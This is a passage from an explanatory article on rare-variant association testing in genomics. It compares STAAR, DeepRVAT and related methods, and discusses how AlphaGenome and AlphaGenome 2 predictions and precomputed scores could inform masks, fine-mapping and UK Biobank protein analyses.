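Methods that use weights still need good masks. *Whole genome sequence analysis of blood lipid levels in >66,000 individuals* used STAAR with seven non-coding masks, including one for promoter variants at sites where cells start copying DNA into RNA. *Scalable approaches for functional analyses of whole-genome sequencing non-coding variants* warns that the results of all such methods depend heavily on how researchers define the regions.

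The *P* values can also be wrong. *A methodology for gene level omics-WAS integration identifies genes influencing traits*, a study of long-lived families, found that the *P* values from STAAR's burden and ACAT tests clustered near 0 and 1. They should be spread evenly if few genes have an effect, so the researchers discarded both tests and kept SKAT. In the dementia study *Application of the STAAR framework in detecting rare variant associations*, the researchers changed the software to leave ACAT-V out of the combined result for some very small groups, such as those whose rarest variants have fewer than ten copies in total. Many of the filtered Atlas masks are probably about that small, so anyone who combines them with STAAR should check for the same problem.

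Before the Atlas, *Gene-based whole genome sequencing meta-analysis of 250 circulating proteins* also weighted coding and regulatory variants by predicted function, using blood protein data from three isolated European populations. Its main example was an association between the protein MPO and coding variants in its own gene. Two variants produced the association, each found in only one cohort, so a search for a variant shared between cohorts would have missed it. The study's software could handle at most 30,000 people per cohort, fewer than the UK Biobank protein data includes.

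### DeepRVAT: learning the weights from traits

STAAR's developers chose the rules that set its weights. *Integration of variant annotations using deep set networks* (Clarke, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepRVAT, a model trained to learn the weights from UK Biobank participants' traits.

DeepRVAT uses 34 annotations for each rare variant, including its frequency, its effect on the protein, and predictions of splicing and gene regulation. A small neural network turns each variant's annotations into a list of numbers. The model then pools the lists for all the rare variants one person has in a gene, and a second network turns the result into an impairment score for that person and gene. Because the second network works on the pooled lists, it can learn that two damaging variants in one gene do not always have twice the effect of one.

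Researchers first use conventional tests to find some genes linked to traits, then train DeepRVAT on those genes. Training adjusts the model's networks until the genes' impairment scores predict the traits as well as possible. All genes and traits share the same networks, so the model can also score genes that were not used in training. Researchers then test the scores against traits as they would an ordinary burden.

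Unlike the Exeter filter, DeepRVAT uses trait data to set its weights. Testing for associations in the same people could therefore produce false ones. Clarke and colleagues reduced this risk with cross-validation, training the model on some participants and using it to score others.

They compared the methods on exomes from 161,822 unrelated UK Biobank participants, using variants with a frequency below 0.1%. Across 21 traits, DeepRVAT found 272 associations between genes and traits, 75% more than a combination of burden and SKAT tests and 6% more than STAAR. Those percentages imply about 155 associations for burden and SKAT, and about 257 for STAAR. Moving from burden and SKAT to STAAR, which uses many annotations, therefore added about 100 associations, while moving from STAAR to DeepRVAT added about 15. The methods differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that good annotations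 matter more than a sophisticated way of combining them.

DeepRVAT found fewer associations when the researchers restricted it to a few basic annotations or to simple additive effects, so both the annotations and the way the model combined them contributed to its results. Its advantage over the other methods was similar on 13 traits not used in training. Its findings also held up better than theirs in the full set of UK Biobank exomes, although that set includes the original participants and so is not an independent cohort.

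DeepRVAT's 75% gain and the Atlas filter's 22% gain are not directly comparable because they were measured against different baselines. DeepRVAT's baseline used only exome variants that disable a protein or change one of its building blocks, while the Atlas analysis started from a broad set of non-coding masks in whole genomes. Nobody has published a comparison of the two approaches on the same non-coding variants.

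The impairment scores can also help predict people's traits. When Clarke and colleagues added them to scores based on common variants, the median relative increase in the share of variation explained was 0.92%. The largest was 8.26%, for the liver enzyme alkaline phosphatase. Rare variants helped much more in identifying people with extreme values. For the 1% of people with the lowest alkaline phosphatase, adding the impairment scores more than tripled the average precision.

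### Could the same approach work for non-coding variants?

AVI learned from variants' frequencies, so it may give too low a score to variants that change a protein without affecting survival. A model trained on protein levels could learn to score them higher if their annotations contain information about the effect.

The protein data suit this kind of training because each protein has an obvious gene to start with, the one that encodes it, whereas for most traits researchers first have to find out which genes matter. A DeepRVAT-style model could take the Atlas's ten AlphaGenome features for every rare variant near the genes that encode the proteins and learn which features predict a change in the protein. The researchers could train it on half the proteins and test it on the other half. The main difficulty would be that few people carry important variants, fewer than 20 in the case of *PLA2G7*.

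Adding new scores to DeepRVAT is straightforward. *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* added three sets of GPN-Star scores to the published annotations, retrained the model and tested 34 traits in the same 161,822 people. That work also used exomes, so it does not show how much such scores would help in enhancers or introns. Nappi, Shilova and colleagues (2025), in *BayesRVAT enhances rare-variant association testing through Bayesian aggregation of functional annotations*, instead use a Bayesian model, which starts with assumptions about how much each annotation should matter and updates them with the data. This could be useful where there are too few carriers to learn the weights from the data alone.

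### PromoterAI and other specialised predictors

Some predictors cover only one kind of variant. PromoterAI, from the sequencing company Illumina, estimates how much a change in a promoter raises or lowers a gene's activity. In 2025 its developers used data that included UK Biobank's protein measurements to show that people with strongly scored promoter variants often had unusual levels of the gene's RNA or protein. That supports the predictions more directly than a link with disease would, but it does not show how many new associations a PromoterAI mask would find, so it is not comparable to the 22%.

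PromoterAI has precomputed scores for positions within 500 letters of where a gene's RNA starts. The Exeter group's upstream masks cover 5,000 letters, so these scores would cover only about a tenth of each mask. PromoterAI would have no score for variant A, which is 2,000 letters before gene Q. The four *PLA2G7* variants are also upstream, and whether PromoterAI has scores for them depends on their exact positions.

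Researchers can combine several specialized tools. *Integrated map of somatic mosaicism across human tissues in 25 individuals* did this for mutations that people acquire during life, counting a mutation as functional if it passed the threshold for at least one of four tools.

| Tool | What it predicts | Where the researchers used it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromoterAI | Promoter effects on expression | Within 500 letters of a gene's start | Top 5% of possible changes there |
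| SpliceAI | Splicing | Inside genes, up to 50 letters from a splice site | Score of at least 0.2 |
| APARENT2 | Where the RNA ends | Within 100 letters of known end sites | Top 5% of possible changes there |
| AlphaGenome | Expression in the matching tissue | Within a million letters of a gene | Change of more than 0.2 on a log₂ scale |

The PromoterAI and APARENT2 thresholds compare each variant only with others in the same kind of region. The Atlas filter could do the same by keeping the top 1% of promoter variants and, separately, the top 1% of distant enhancer variants. Enhancer variants would then no longer be ranked against exaggerated promoter predictions. However, important variants are more common in some kinds of region than in others, and keeping a fixed share from each would ignore that difference.

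The mosaicism researchers also matched each AlphaGenome prediction to the tissue the mutation came from, which an AVI filter can't do.

### AlphaGenome 2 and common variants

Predictions can also help after an association test. A study of common variants may easily show that a stretch of DNA affects a trait, but linkage disequilibrium leaves it unclear which of the correlated variants is responsible. Choosing among them is called fine-mapping.

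If exactly one variant in the region is responsible, the probability that it is variant *j* is

$$P_j = \frac{\pi_j B_j}{\sum_k \pi_k B_k}.$$

Here *B* measures how well the association data fit each candidate, and π is how likely the candidate seemed beforehand. Suppose ten variants near gene Q are almost always inherited together, so the data fit all ten equally well. Without other information, each has a 10% chance of being the cause. If a prediction from the DNA makes one of them 20 times as likely beforehand as any other, its chance rises to 20/29, or 69%. A wrong prediction would point to the wrong variant but leave the association with the region intact, whereas in a rare-variant test it can hide the association completely.

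AlphaGenome 2, released in November 2026, is designed for this kind of work. Like the first model, it takes a million letters of DNA, along with a tissue, cell type or cell state, which Gayoso and colleagues call a condition. The condition adjusts how the network processes the DNA, starting in the earliest layers, whereas the first model predicted a fixed list of tracks. Researchers can also derive a condition from RNA measurements of their own cells, so the model can make predictions for a cell state that was not in its training data, without retraining.

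Much of the new training data came from single-cell experiments, which measure each cell separately instead of a whole tissue at once. The developers added 3,977 tracks from 36 human and mouse single-cell studies, and later trained the model on individual cells sampled from 107 million human RNA profiles.

AlphaGenome 2 doubled recall at 90% precision in a test on single-cell eQTLs, which are variants associated with a gene's RNA level in a particular type of cell. If a test contained 1,000 causal variants and an older model picked out 100 of them along with 11 wrong ones, AlphaGenome 2 would pick out 200 along with 22 wrong ones, so about 90% of each model's picks would be correct. AlphaGenome 2 would still miss 800 causal variants, so we can't tell from the doubling alone what share of them it finds.

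The manuscript also reports that the model can identify causal variants in regions associated with complex traits. The developers scored nearly 7 million common and trait-associated variants to suggest which variant is responsible in each region, which gene it acts on, whether it raises or lowers that gene's activity, and in which cells. The single-cell results are firmer evidence, because the abstract gives no success rate for complex traits, where the right answer is usually unknown.

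### What AlphaGenome 2 could add to a rare-variant analysis

Researchers could build masks from predicted effects in a single cell type, because a variant with a strong effect in one relevant cell type may not stand out in a score that covers the whole body. Macrophages release much of the PLA2G7 in blood, so a mask for *PLA2G7* could keep the variants with the largest predicted effects in macrophages. For body mass index, researchers could use predicted effects in neurons that regulate appetite.

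They would need to choose the cell type in advance. Testing 300 cell types for every region and keeping the best result would multiply the number of tests by 300, which could raise the required *z* from 5.75 to about 6.65. Related cell types give similar masks, so the actual increase would be smaller, but it could still cancel much of the benefit.

A burden test on the mixture of effects in the 2025 Exeter study would keep only about 30% of the full signal, so signed predictions might also help. Researchers could multiply each variant's weight by +1 or −1 according to its predicted direction. If the predictions were right 80% of the time, the test would keep 60% of the signal. At 65% accuracy it would do no better than the unsigned test, and below that it would do worse. The first AlphaGenome model also predicts direction, so researchers could try this without waiting for AlphaGenome 2.

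No published study appears to have used AlphaGenome 2 in a rare-variant analysis yet. The scores for 7 million variants don't help much, because nearly all the variants in the protein masks are too rare to be among them. Someone would first have to run the new model on the about 182 million rare variants near the protein genes.

### What precomputed scores change in practice

Researchers can copy a file of stored AlphaGenome predictions onto UK Biobank's secure platform and look up participants' variants there, so no participant data leave the platform. Without stored predictions, they would have to install the model on the platform and pay for the chips to run it, or send lists of participants' variants to an outside server, which data-protection rules may forbid.

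The file is also a manageable size. Google DeepMind puts the full Atlas at one petabyte, or a million gigabytes, but Switzerland Omics reports that the AVI scores for all 9 billion single-nucleotide variants take up only 88.5 GB. Keeping only variants that score 20 or more would leave less than 1 GB. A separate file of splicing scores is 20.6 GB. With these files, researchers can choose variants for a mask just by matching positions and letters between two tables.

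Geneticists have used precomputed annotations for years. FAVOR, the database that many STAAR users rely on, stores many kinds of annotation for variants across the genome, and CADD and SpliceAI scores can also be downloaded as files. The Atlas adds predictions that would take far more computing to produce. But its main downloads contain summaries, so a researcher who wants the predicted change in liver RNA for millions of variants still has to query the full Atlas or run the model.

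The Atlas is free for non-commercial research through a website and an API, which lets a program request predictions from Google's servers. At the September launch, Google DeepMind said commercial use through Google Cloud would follow "soon". Drug companies could already use the original AlphaGenome model commercially through Google Cloud's Model Garden. With a thousand chips, a large company could score the 182 million variants in about two days to produce its own lookup table.

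Academic researchers can download the original AlphaGenome model from Hugging Face and run it inside a secure platform. According to Toolome's *AlphaGenome 2*, an entry in a directory of biology software, Google DeepMind has not released AlphaGenome 2 itself, so researchers can use it only through the API. Its predictions are free for non-commercial use, but companies need a private preview or Google Cloud. The terms also forbid training other models on its outputs, which could rule out a DeepRVAT-style model that takes AlphaGenome 2 predictions as inputs. It would be safest to ask Google DeepMind before building one. Using the predictions as a simple filter or a fixed set of weights should not raise the same problem, because it involves no training.
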